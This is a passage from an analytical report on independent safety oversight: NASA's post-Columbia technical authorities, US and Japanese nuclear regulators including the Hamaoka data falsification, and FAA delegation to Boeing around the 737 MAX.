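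Its main recommendation was an independent Technical Engineering Authority, responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and all waivers to them. At a minimum, the authority would:

- develop and maintain technical standards for every part of the shuttle programme;
- be the only body able to grant waivers to those standards;
- analyse trends and risks, from subsystems up to the whole enterprise;
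- own the systems for analysing possible failures and reporting hazards;
- analyse hazards across the shuttle as a whole;
- decide what counts as an anomaly;
- verify independently that a shuttle is ready to launch;
- approve the plan for recertifying the shuttle.

NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office have its own resources and direct line authority over the whole shuttle safety organization. It wanted the shuttle's integration office to cover every element, including the orbiter, which had its own office.

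This design resembles SUBSAFE more than Naval Reactors, which has no safety office. Under it, the programme could no longer have decided by itself that a foam strike was not an anomaly.

NASA needed a detailed plan for the reorganization before flying again, but did not have to complete it. In September 2003, Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the House Committee on Science's hearing *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, said that NASA had been "trumpeting" changes to its safety organization that did not appear to address any of the problems the board had found.

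### An inquiry appointed by NASA

The board itself had faced questions about its independence. Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's Administrator, had appointed it under a NASA charter that required it to use NASA's support staff and facilities. In March 2003 Defense Daily compared this to an airline choosing the panel that investigates its crash. Jim Hall, a former chairman of the NTSB, had offered in 1994 to have the NTSB lead any future shuttle inquiry, but NASA had decided to run its own.

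The most obvious conflict of interest was that senior managers involved in Columbia's flight were also helping to manage the investigation. The board's chairman, the retired admiral Harold Gehman, asked O'Keefe on 25 February to remove them. O'Keefe refused three days later, arguing that this would look like prejudging the facts. He soon agreed, although mid-level NASA experts stayed. O'Keefe had also confirmed in writing that the board could examine whether NASA's budget or management had contributed to the accident. By the end the board had more than 120 staff, though it also relied on some 400 NASA engineers. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, the board gave organizational causes as much weight as the foam, which is reasonable evidence that NASA had not controlled its conclusions.

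The board may have been less detached from the Navy. Of the 22 experts who supported it early on, six had backgrounds in nuclear submarines and only two came from the NTSB. Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, briefed the board on SUBSAFE. The board learned a lot about how SUBSAFE should work, but its report describes the programme almost entirely as a success, at a time when Elaine Thomas was still falsifying tests on submarine steel.

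### The Independent Technical Authority

NASA's first response included an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists could quickly examine important technical problems. A separate technical authority would own the requirements. O'Keefe described it as one of the board's most difficult organizational recommendations, and SpaceNews reported that Cantrell would help establish and lead it from June 2004.

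The Independent Technical Authority was a network of people rather than an office. The Administrator delegated authority to NASA's chief engineer, who gave "warrants" to recognized experts. Each warrant covered either a system, such as the orbiter or the space station, or an engineering discipline, and its holder set requirements and approved exceptions in that area. Warrant holders did not report to programme managers, and their funding came from a headquarters pool. Both groups had equal authority on human safety and could take disagreements to headquarters.

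In the summer of 2005 the chief engineer's office had researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) examine the plan. The office had seen the researchers' earlier simulation of NASA's safety culture, according to the MIT laboratory's later *ESMD Final Report*. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues describe the study in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (2005). They started with four ways the authority could go wrong: approving unsafe decisions, blocking safe ones, taking too long, or deciding well without affecting what NASA built and flew. They applied these to each part of the organization and listed about 250 risks.

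They then built a simulation from nine connected models, covering factors such as launch rates, safety staffing, the shuttle's age and the authority's credibility. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying the assumptions about the authority by up to 30% in either direction. The authority succeeded in more than 75% of runs. Its credibility rose quickly and later slipped as people grew complacent, but risk stayed low for a long time.

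In the other runs, some combination of money, staff and support was too weak, and the authority's credibility rose and then collapsed. Past a certain point the decline reinforced itself. More incidents meant more work for the investigators, who cut corners, which led to worse repairs and more incidents. After accidents began, managers put more resources into safety, but by then the warrant holders had too little credibility to use them well. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

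The 75% applies to the model and is not the probability that the real authority would have worked. With 200 runs, the sampling error is only about six percentage points, but the larger uncertainty is whether the model resembled NASA. The researchers based it on NASA's plan and their own experience of the agency, and had no record of a similar authority at NASA to check it against. In an earlier run, the authority reduced risk, but the researchers had represented it as better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, which came close to assuming the result. The authority's own programme also paid for part of the research.

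The study was more useful for finding weak points. Warrant holders had their own budget and chain of command, but depended on "trusted agents", engineers at the centres who gathered and analysed information for them while also working on projects. Dulac and colleagues warned that pressure on those projects could still affect what the warrant holders knew. They also found that a growing number of waivers was a poor early warning, because it became noticeable only once risk was rising fast. A backlog of incidents under investigation or difficulty recruiting the best engineers would show trouble sooner.

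### Moving authority back into engineering

NASA did not keep the arrangement long enough to test these predictions. The shuttle flew again in the summer of 2005. That August, seven members of the group monitoring NASA's preparations warned in the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) that judging the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment. Michael Griffin, the new Administrator, then began replacing the warrants with authority inside the centres' existing engineering organizations.

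Under Griffin's rules, programme managers could not change the technical requirements for safe operation. Before a flight, the technical authority certified that the requirements were good enough, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety organization certified that the programme manager had complied. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* lists separate authorities for engineering, safety and health.

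| | Board's recommendation | Independent Technical Authority | Later technical authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the requirements | One authority outside the programme | Individual warrant holders | Engineering, safety and health organizations |
| Who pays | Headquarters | A headquarters pool | Sources independent of the programme |
| Who settles a dispute over an exception | The authority | Headquarters, if the two sides cannot agree | Successive levels of management, up to the Administrator |

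The change had a sensible purpose, since Naval Reactors also leaves safety to the engineers who do the work. But the director of Naval Reactors is responsible for the whole system, whereas NASA's engineering organizations serve programmes run by other people. NASA did keep some financial separation. Its 2008 *Technical Authority FAQs* say that programmes do not fund the people who hold technical authority. According to NASA slides, a safety lead paid by a project can support the process but has no technical authority. The slides also show that safety authority for projects runs through the centre director, not directly from headquarters as the board wanted.

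The second shuttle flight after Columbia, in July 2006, shows how this worked in practice. Programme managers decided to launch, but engineering and safety officials appealed, worried about foam coming off another part of the tank. Griffin heard the appeal, approved the launch, and the crew returned safely. In NASA's *From the Administrator* (2013), Griffin cited the case as proof that the process worked. The process did bring a disagreement about foam to the top of the agency, which had not happened with Columbia. But a programme manager in SUBSAFE could not have appealed the technical authority's refusal in the same way. The safe landing doesn't show who was right, since most earlier flights with foam strikes had also landed safely.

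### Starliner

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule tested the later arrangement on a spacecraft that NASA had bought as a service. In June 2024 the capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station, and several thrusters failed before it docked. After weeks of argument, NASA sent it home without the crew. The astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025, about nine months after leaving for a planned eight-day trip. Managers took the thruster failures far more seriously than managers had taken the damage to Columbia, although in 2024 they also had another spacecraft available.

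In February 2025 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel commended NASA's handling of the Starliner flight, as Tribou reported in *Watchdog panel's annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue*. By December the panel was much more critical. NASA had not formally declared a mishap or close call, which would have made its safety office responsible for the investigation. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, panel member Charles Precourt said this contributed to a long period in which it was unclear who owned the risk and who could make the decision. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, but more than twenty years later, NASA's failure to classify an obvious problem still kept its safety office from taking charge.

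A NASA-chartered investigation team reached similar conclusions about the pressure on engineers. It found that leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme had communicated a "posture of risk acceptance", which divided the joint team (quoted in Roberto, 2026). NASA published the report in February 2026 and reclassified the flight as a mishap of the most serious type. A week later, it replaced two senior spaceflight managers (SpacePolicyOnline, *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*).

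The panel's 2025 annual report, which NASA summarized that month, listed several connected problems, including technical authority, staffing, budgets and the way NASA buys spacecraft. It recommended changing how NASA governs those purchases and requiring prompt declarations of mishaps and close calls. Administrator Jared Isaacman promised to move from "insight" back to "oversight" and to bring contractors' engineering jobs into NASA, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. This would reverse part of NASA's 1996 changes to the shuttle programme. But the panel warned that budget cuts would leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, as SpaceQ reported in *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. To refuse an unsafe exception, technical authorities need engineers who understand the contractor's design well enough to recognize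 it.

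## Nuclear oversight bodies in the United States and Japan

NASA's technical authorities work for the agency that flies the missions. Governments have gone further with nuclear power and put the regulator in a separate body. The United States did this for civilian reactors in 1974, and Japan did it in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. American nuclear weapons plants have a weaker arrangement, in which an outside board can inspect and advise but cannot give orders.

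### The 1974 split

From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission, where Rickover held his civilian post, had to both build up a private nuclear power industry and license its reactors. It gave its regulatory staff their own director in 1961, but the same commissioners stayed in charge of both jobs. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, inspection and safety rules for civilian reactors. Research, reactor development and weapons production went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

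Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission mainly changed whom nuclear regulators reported to. The five commissioners of the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no duty to promote the industry. They served fixed five-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president could remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Staff and methods changed much less, because the NRC inherited the old commission's regulatory staff and rules. Most of the NRC's money now comes from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress sets its budget, so a utility cannot punish an inspector by paying less.

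This separation did not keep a plant owner's finances from influencing the NRC's safety decisions. In 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The owner wanted to wait for its next refuelling stop, and the two sides settled on mid-February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the reactor's cooling water. The owner had no authority over the NRC, which had the power to close the plant, but the NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

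### A board that can only advise

The 1974 act did not give the NRC authority over the weapons plants. The Department of Energy owns them, hires contractors to run them and sets their nuclear safety rules. The law describes the energy secretary as the plants' "operator and regulator" (quoted in Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*).

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, when the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had made lawmakers doubt that the Department could police itself. It has about 110 staff to watch roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, as Congress's auditors are now called. The president appoints its five members, who need the Senate's approval and must be respected experts in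 nuclear safety. It works as follows:

1. The Department and its contractors must give the board prompt and unfettered access to sites, people and information. The board keeps staff permanently at five of the sites and publishes their weekly reports.
2. If the board finds a serious problem, its members vote on a formal recommendation, send it to the energy secretary and publish it for comment.
3. The secretary must answer in writing. The secretary may reject all or part of the recommendation, but the board can then repeat it, and the secretary has to explain the final decision to Congress.
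4. If the secretary accepts, the Department writes a plan. The board follows its progress and reports to Congress every year on its recommendations and any outstanding safety problems.

The board can only make it awkward for the secretary to ignore a problem; it cannot fine anyone, write a rule or close a building. Most of its work is less formal. In fiscal year 2024 it sent the Department 20 letters about safety issues, half of which required a reply. One letter concerned a planned plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, whose designers had assumed that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and get out before receiving any radiation. The board pointed out that the Department's other plutonium plants did not rely on this assumption, and asked for a written explanation.

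The board cannot give orders, so access matters more to it than anything else, and the Department controls that access day to day. In 2018 the Department issued an order that narrowed what its staff had to show the board. The board could not have won this dispute alone, but Congress strengthened its legal right of access the next year, and the board and the Department later signed an agreement on how to apply that right.

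### Recommendation 2004-1

In 2003 the Department was planning to do at its weapons sites much of what NASA had done with the shuttle in 1996. *Safety Management of Complex, High-Hazard Organizations* (Matthews, McConnell and DiNunno, 2004) describes three planned changes: new contracts would pay contractors more for finishing on time and within budget, field offices would take over more decisions from headquarters, and contractors would do more of the checking of their own work.

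The board held eight public hearings on these plans. The witnesses included Beckett of Naval Reactors and people from the NRC and the Columbia investigation. DNFSB's *Recommendation 2004-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (2004) lists the board's concerns: more emphasis on productivity, less technical knowledge among senior leaders, no strong safety research and weaker central oversight. The board thought the early steps might already have done harm. At Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado, a fire had broken out in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The site had used a generic procedure to save time, instead of one that would have identified the job's particular hazards.

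The recommendation had four parts. The Department should hand safety authority to field offices and contractors only once they had the skills and experience to use it. It should give one central, technically competent authority control over safety requirements and waivers, and keep up its research. It should set out an unbroken line of responsibility from the secretary to each site. Before the final handover, senior officials should report to the secretary on what they had done about the first three parts. The second part is close to what the Columbia investigators had wanted for NASA, except that the new authority would be part of the Department.

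The Department's own staff had already found much of this. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department that runs the weapons programme, had asked a team of insiders to compare it with NASA. That February, NNSA (2004) found that programme managers responsible for cost and schedule also controlled technical requirements and waivers. The team warned that abrupt cuts in oversight had left the agency "vulnerable to failure" and proposed an office of chief engineer. Insiders could therefore find the weakness without an outside board, but the head of the NNSA was free to reject their proposals, whereas the secretary had to answer the board in public.

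The secretary accepted the recommendation in July 2004. In December, the Department of Energy (DOE) sent a plan that promised "Central Technical Authorities", and it revised the plan the following June. DNFSB (2005) accepted the revised plan with one condition. DOE gave the new title to under secretaries, each advised by a chief of nuclear safety. The under secretaries were senior enough to be heard, but they also ran the programmes, so the same people were responsible for both the requirements and the schedules. The Navy's SUBSAFE programme exists largely to keep those responsibilities separate.

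The board took almost ten years to close the recommendation. When it did so on 1 May 2014 (DNFSB, 2014), one commitment was still outstanding, to verify that federal officials could oversee safety. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB Closes Nuclear Safety Oversight Recommendation* (2014) reported that the members promised to keep watching this, partly because of recent shortcomings. Eleven weeks before the closure, a drum of waste from Los Alamos had burst in the Department's underground repository in New Mexico and released radioactive material. The Department's investigators named weak oversight by its field office and headquarters among the causes. Ten years after accepting the recommendation, the Department still had the main problem it was meant to fix. The recommendation may still have achieved something, since the Department might have cut central oversight further without it.

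### Fukushima and regulatory capture

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant, whose main buildings stood on ground 10 metres above the sea. The water knocked out almost all the plant's power, and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, reported to the cabinet and was supposed to check the regulator's work.

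Parliament appointed its own commission of inquiry, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which called the accident man-made in its July 2012 report. Since 2006 the regulator and the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), had known that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power at the site. The regulator also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk, but did not order the company to act. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there. The company asked a civil engineering society to study the question further, and gave the regulator the figure four days before the disaster.

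The inquiry described this as regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. It gave two main reasons. The ministry moved its officials between posts every few years, so people who had been regulating reactors could soon be promoting them. Few officials stayed long enough to become experts, while TEPCO's engineers spent whole careers on the same plants. The company therefore knew far more than its regulator, and used this knowledge to delay or weaken new rules. In the inquiry's view, the normal relationship between regulator and company had been reversed.

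Japan's second oversight body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, was no better. When it considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, it decided that they need not, and asked the operators to write the justification. Japan formally had two checks on its reactors, but both bodies relied on the operators' knowledge and shared their belief that a severe accident would not happen. This is close to the worst case in the earlier calculation of shared conditions.

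### A new regulator and a refusal at Tsuruga

Parliament replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). The law that created the NRA requires it to report to parliament each year, according to the authority's annual report for the 2025 fiscal year. The changes directly addressed most of the inquiry's findings.

| | Until 2012 | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the regulator sits | In the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Attached to the environment ministry, but independent of it by law |
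| Who makes the decisions | Ministry officials | Five commissioners, whom the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent |
| Where its staff go next | Often to other posts in the same ministry | Not to offices that promote nuclear power, apart from early exceptions |
| Who estimates the earthquake and tsunami risk | The operator, with the regulator reviewing | The operator, with the regulator reviewing |

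The authority wrote stricter standards, and every existing reactor had to meet them before it could restart. One standard forbids important buildings on top of a fault that may still be active. Reactor 2 at Tsuruga, on the Sea of Japan coast, had a possibly active fault nearby. In 2020 the authority's reviewers noticed that the operator, Japan Atomic Power, had changed its descriptions of rock samples from the site. The changes made the fault look less active, according to Japan Today's *Watchdog halts Tsuruga nuclear safety assessment after data tampering* (2021). The authority stopped the review until the company could show that it managed its data properly. The review resumed, stopped again over further errors, and ended in November 2024, when the authority refused a restart for the first time under the new standards.

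A captured regulator would be very unlikely to have done this. But the Tsuruga case was also relatively easy to check, because the reviewers could compare the altered descriptions with earlier ones and examine the rock at the site. It also helped that Japan Atomic Power had the burden of showing that the fault was inactive and did not run under the reactor, so any remaining doubt counted against the company.

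### The Hamaoka earthquake data

The authority did much worse with Hamaoka, a plant about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo in an area where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart reactors 3 and 4, which required it to work out the strongest shaking the plant might face. One method it used simulates many small earthquakes and combines them to estimate the shaking of a large one. The method has a random element, so each run produces a different wave.

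Chubu told the authority that it ran the simulation 20 times for each case and used the wave closest to the average. It actually had a contractor pick favourable waves from more than 1,000, and sometimes nearly 30,000, as NEI Magazine reported. Employees first chose the wave they wanted and then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). The authority's reviewers saw 20 waves with a typical one in the middle, as the stated method would produce, and in 2023 they broadly approved the company's estimate.

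A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu reported in September 2026 that it had found improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 suspect assessments it examined. The falsification had begun by about 2012, and senior managers had dismissed internal warnings in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu also had experts from outside the responsible department review its work, but Wakasugi (2026), an engineer who wrote about the committee's report, notes that this check failed too. The committee didn't link the president or the chairman directly to the fraud. But top managers had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the application team for its slow progress, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026).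 The president and the chairman both resigned, and Chubu withdrew its applications, though it intends to apply again.

The authority was independent of Chubu in its reporting line, funding and staff, and it could keep the reactors shut. But it had no information of its own, and it reviewed a complete set of numbers that somebody had already altered, as the Navy's auditors of submarine steel had done.

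The fraud was exposed by a tip that reached the authority in February 2025 through its scheme for reporting safety concerns. This counts in favour of an outside body, because people inside Chubu had tried the company's own channels without success. The authority handled the next steps less well. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) reports that it questioned Chubu at several meetings from May 2025, and that the company admitted in December that it had found misconduct. Investigators later discovered that, after the questioning began, Chubu had gathered or rewritten data for 69 of the 225 assessments. An early, unannounced inspection might have secured the originals. The authority stopped the review in January 2026. Later that month, a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency began a two-week assessment of the authority and praised its leadership and transparent decisions. Such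 an assessment may therefore reveal little about whether a regulator's data are true.

Tomoyuki Sugiyama, one of the five commissioners, discussed the criticism in a speech to the industry's safety institute (2026). In his personal view, it is unrealistic to review applications on the assumption that they may contain lies. He argued that reviewers and applicants cannot have a useful technical discussion unless they trust each other's competence and honesty. He preferred that companies keep records that others could trace and verify, and hoped the institute might review how companies prepare their applications. In November a member of parliament asked the authority to run its own analyses to prevent another such case, but it declined, according to the Communist Party newspaper Shimbun Akahata (2026).

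Sugiyama has a point about discussion, since a reviewer who suspects everything will learn less from the applicant's engineers. But if every company is subject to random checks, as in routine financial auditing, being checked doesn't imply suspicion. The checks can also be small. If Chubu's chosen wave was one standard deviation weaker than the true average, the difference would have been obvious from 20 new random waves, whose average would usually fall within about a fifth of a standard deviation of the true one. In practice, a wave has different strengths at different frequencies, and the authority would need the contractor's inputs and people able to run the model, which are reasons to repeat only a few of the calculations. A review by the industry's institute would add another checker, but the operators fund the institute, and its reviewers might well read the same documents.

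### American independence since 2025

While Japan was dealing with Hamaoka, the United States was weakening some of the protections it had adopted in 1974. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on reform of the NRC. It requires the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on the continued operation of existing reactors within 12. To enforce these deadlines, it caps the hourly fees that the commission can charge. It also orders staff cuts, a complete revision of the commission's regulations by November 2026, and a reconsideration of the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

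The administration argues that the NRC has made nuclear power too slow and expensive to build. According to the order, only two of the reactors the commission has authorized for construction since 1978 have entered commercial operation, and the commission guards against remote risks while ignoring the drawbacks of having less nuclear power. The order sets a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. Many people outside the administration share part of this complaint. In 2024 Congress passed a law, with large majorities from both parties, directing the NRC to license more efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. A regulator gets the blame for accidents but very little for plants that nobody builds, so it has a reason to be too cautious.

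Critics such as Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the NRC, and the Union of Concerned Scientists reply that a regulator exposed to pressure from politicians and industry makes an accident more likely. The danger comes from combining fixed deadlines with fewer staff and a national target for new reactors. A well-staffed regulator might meet a deadline without making its reviews less thorough. At Hamaoka, the restart schedule put pressure on the company's employees but not on the regulator, whereas a late application under the order would put pressure on both.

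Two other changes affect the reporting line more directly. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to law and long precedent. A White House spokeswoman answered that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals, and that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority. On this view, voters can hold an agency to account only if the president they elect controls it. The constitutional argument is serious, but accepting it means that commissioners can lose their jobs over an unwelcome safety decision. The other change was a separate order that had the Department of Energy authorize a group of privately built test reactors without an NRC licence, with the aim of starting up three by 4 July 2026. For those reactors, the department that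 promotes the technology also approves its safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did before 1974.

The DNFSB lost its quorum of three in January 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reported that only Patricia Lee remained when the acting chairman's term ended that October. Lee knows the weapons sites well, having spent two decades in leadership roles at the Savannah River National Laboratory, according to ANS's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. But her experience alone is a poor substitute for a full board of five members with different backgrounds.

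The vacancies arose under more than one administration. The board has not had all five members since 2017, and it also lacked a quorum from October 2023 to July 2024. A 2019 law made the problem worse by stopping most members from staying on after their terms expired. It was meant to clear out a board whose members had quarrelled for years, but finding and confirming a replacement can take more than a year. Exchange Monitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future* reported that the White House had nominated nobody by October 2025, although the departing chairman had heard that officials were vetting two candidates.

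The board can still hold hearings and make formal recommendations, which the secretary has to answer in writing, for one year after losing its quorum. It issued its latest formal recommendation, on moving radioactive material around Los Alamos, in January 2024, when it had only two members. Department officials told GAO that the vacancies did not affect their daily dealings with the board. The Spokesman-Review calculated that the board would lose these powers by January 2026 unless new members arrived. After that, its staff can still inspect the sites and write to the Department, but the board can offer little more than non-binding advice.

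## Aircraft certification and accident investigation in the United States

Two federal agencies are responsible for air safety in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, approves aircraft designs and runs air traffic control. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, including those the FAA contributed to. It is far more independent of the industry than the FAA, but like the board that monitors the nuclear weapons plants, it can only recommend changes.

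### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Since the 1920s, American aviation regulators have relied on delegation, in which a manufacturer's own employees carry out checks on the regulator's behalf. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer and supervised them directly. Under rules adopted in 2005, it began to authorize organizations, which choose and manage the engineers. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company that represents the FAA. Its members can approve designs and inspect aircraft, but Boeing pays them, and most can expect to spend the rest of their careers there.

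The best argument for delegation is the amount of work. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do it all itself. Boeing's unit alone had more than 1,000 workers in 2024, according to Air Freight News. The government could recover the money through fees, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, but finding the people would be harder. The people who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best, and an engineer inside the company can see problems that never appear in the documents sent to a regulator. Much of the work is also routine, such as confirming that a bracket meets a long-established strength requirement. American airlines went almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash while the FAA delegated most of this work, although pilots, maintenance and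 air traffic control deserve much of the credit.

Delegation is riskier when a design is new and the regulator has to rely on the manufacturer to explain it.

### How the 737 MAX software changed

Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). The size and position of the plane's new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software to make it feel like earlier versions, as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

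MCAS was originally meant for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never make. That version activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the g-force were high. It could move the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time.

Test flights in 2016 showed that the aircraft also handled poorly at low speed when close to a stall, so Boeing extended MCAS to cover this. Because a slow aircraft does not produce high g-forces, Boeing no longer required them for MCAS to activate. It also raised the limit on stabilizer movement to 2.5 degrees, because the stabilizer has less effect at low speed. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate a system about four times as powerful as before, although the aircraft had two such sensors. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it. The reliance on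 a single sensor and the repeated commands are the first items on the list of safety issues that the FAA (2021) reviewed before letting the aircraft fly again.

Boeing had classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a category in which the FAA tolerates about one failure in 100,000 flight-hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is 10,000 times stricter, at one in a billion flight-hours, and no single fault may be enough to cause one. The milder classification assumed that pilots would react quickly, although most did not know that MCAS existed. Federal guidelines allowed four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten and called the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing withheld that result from the FAA, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final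 Committee Report* (2020).

Boeing told some FAA staff that it had extended MCAS to low speeds, but the group that decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. In 2016 that group agreed that Boeing could leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. FAA engineers were also working from a safety analysis that still gave the limit as 0.6 degrees.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. False readings from one sensor had made its flight-control software, MCAS, force the nose down repeatedly. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing revised MCAS, and relied on reminding pilots how to respond. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, following the same malfunction. The two crashes killed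 346 people.

### What the reviews found

The FAA chartered an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had approved the 737 Max's flight controls. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, led the panel, which included members from NASA and from regulators in Europe, China, Brazil and elsewhere, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and had been too little involved, to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (AINonline, 2019). It also found that the project had too few FAA specialists and that there were signs of "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA (Insurance Journal, 2019).

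These findings point to a weakness in how the FAA decided what to delegate. It was supposed to keep the riskiest items, but it judged risk largely from Boeing's descriptions. When MCAS became more dangerous and Boeing's descriptions did not reflect the change, nothing prompted the FAA to take the work back.

The House committee's majority staff reached harsher conclusions after an eighteen-month inquiry. They described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing and documented several cases in which employees authorized to act for the FAA had failed to alert it to possible problems. Hart's panel put more weight on fragmented communication, which left different FAA offices with only part of the information. There is evidence for both explanations. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training, although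 a jury later acquitted the only one charged. Better communication would have helped in either case, but a regulator that depends on one company for information has little protection against deliberate concealment.

The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, when work on certifying the MAX was at its height. Of the authorized employees who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The respondents may not have been typical, and the survey covered more than the MAX. But these employees were supposed to put the FAA's interests ahead of Boeing's, and that safeguard is weak if more than a quarter of them are afraid to object.

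Taking the work back from Boeing would not have solved everything, because FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case fragments from an exploding engine cut them. Engine fragments had disabled a DC-10's hydraulics in 1989, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that the change was impractical. In a draft survey, many FAA employees said their senior leaders were too focused on helping industry achieve its goals. The FAA faced pressure similar to that on Japan's captured nuclear regulator, though it did not defer to industry as completely.

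### Boeing's delegated powers since 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA may not delegate certification work on a safety-critical design feature to Boeing until the agency has checked the assumptions about human behavior. This rule directly addresses the four-second assumption. The act also gave the FAA a say in who joins a company's delegated unit, required manufacturers to disclose information about safety-critical systems, and prohibited interference with employees acting for the FAA.

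It also set up an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture, which reported in February 2024. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and interviewed more than 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between what senior managers believed about safety and what employees said. Boeing had reorganized its delegated unit so that its members reported to managers inside the unit, which made interference less likely. But the company could still retaliate against them through decisions about pay and layoffs.

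The expert panel was finishing its work when the cover over an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX on 5 January 2024. Workers at Boeing had removed the cover for a repair and left out the four bolts that held it in place. Delegation was not the direct cause, because the FAA itself had certified this aircraft as safe to operate. It had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Inspectors issue these certificates at the very end of production, when cabin lining hides the bolts, so moving this step from Boeing to the FAA made it more independent but did not make missing bolts easier to see.

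The FAA had nearly returned signing authority to Boeing by then. Some FAA officials asked to do so in August 2023, even though the data showed an expected rise in the number of problems per inspection, according to an inspector general's report cited by the Senate Commerce Committee.

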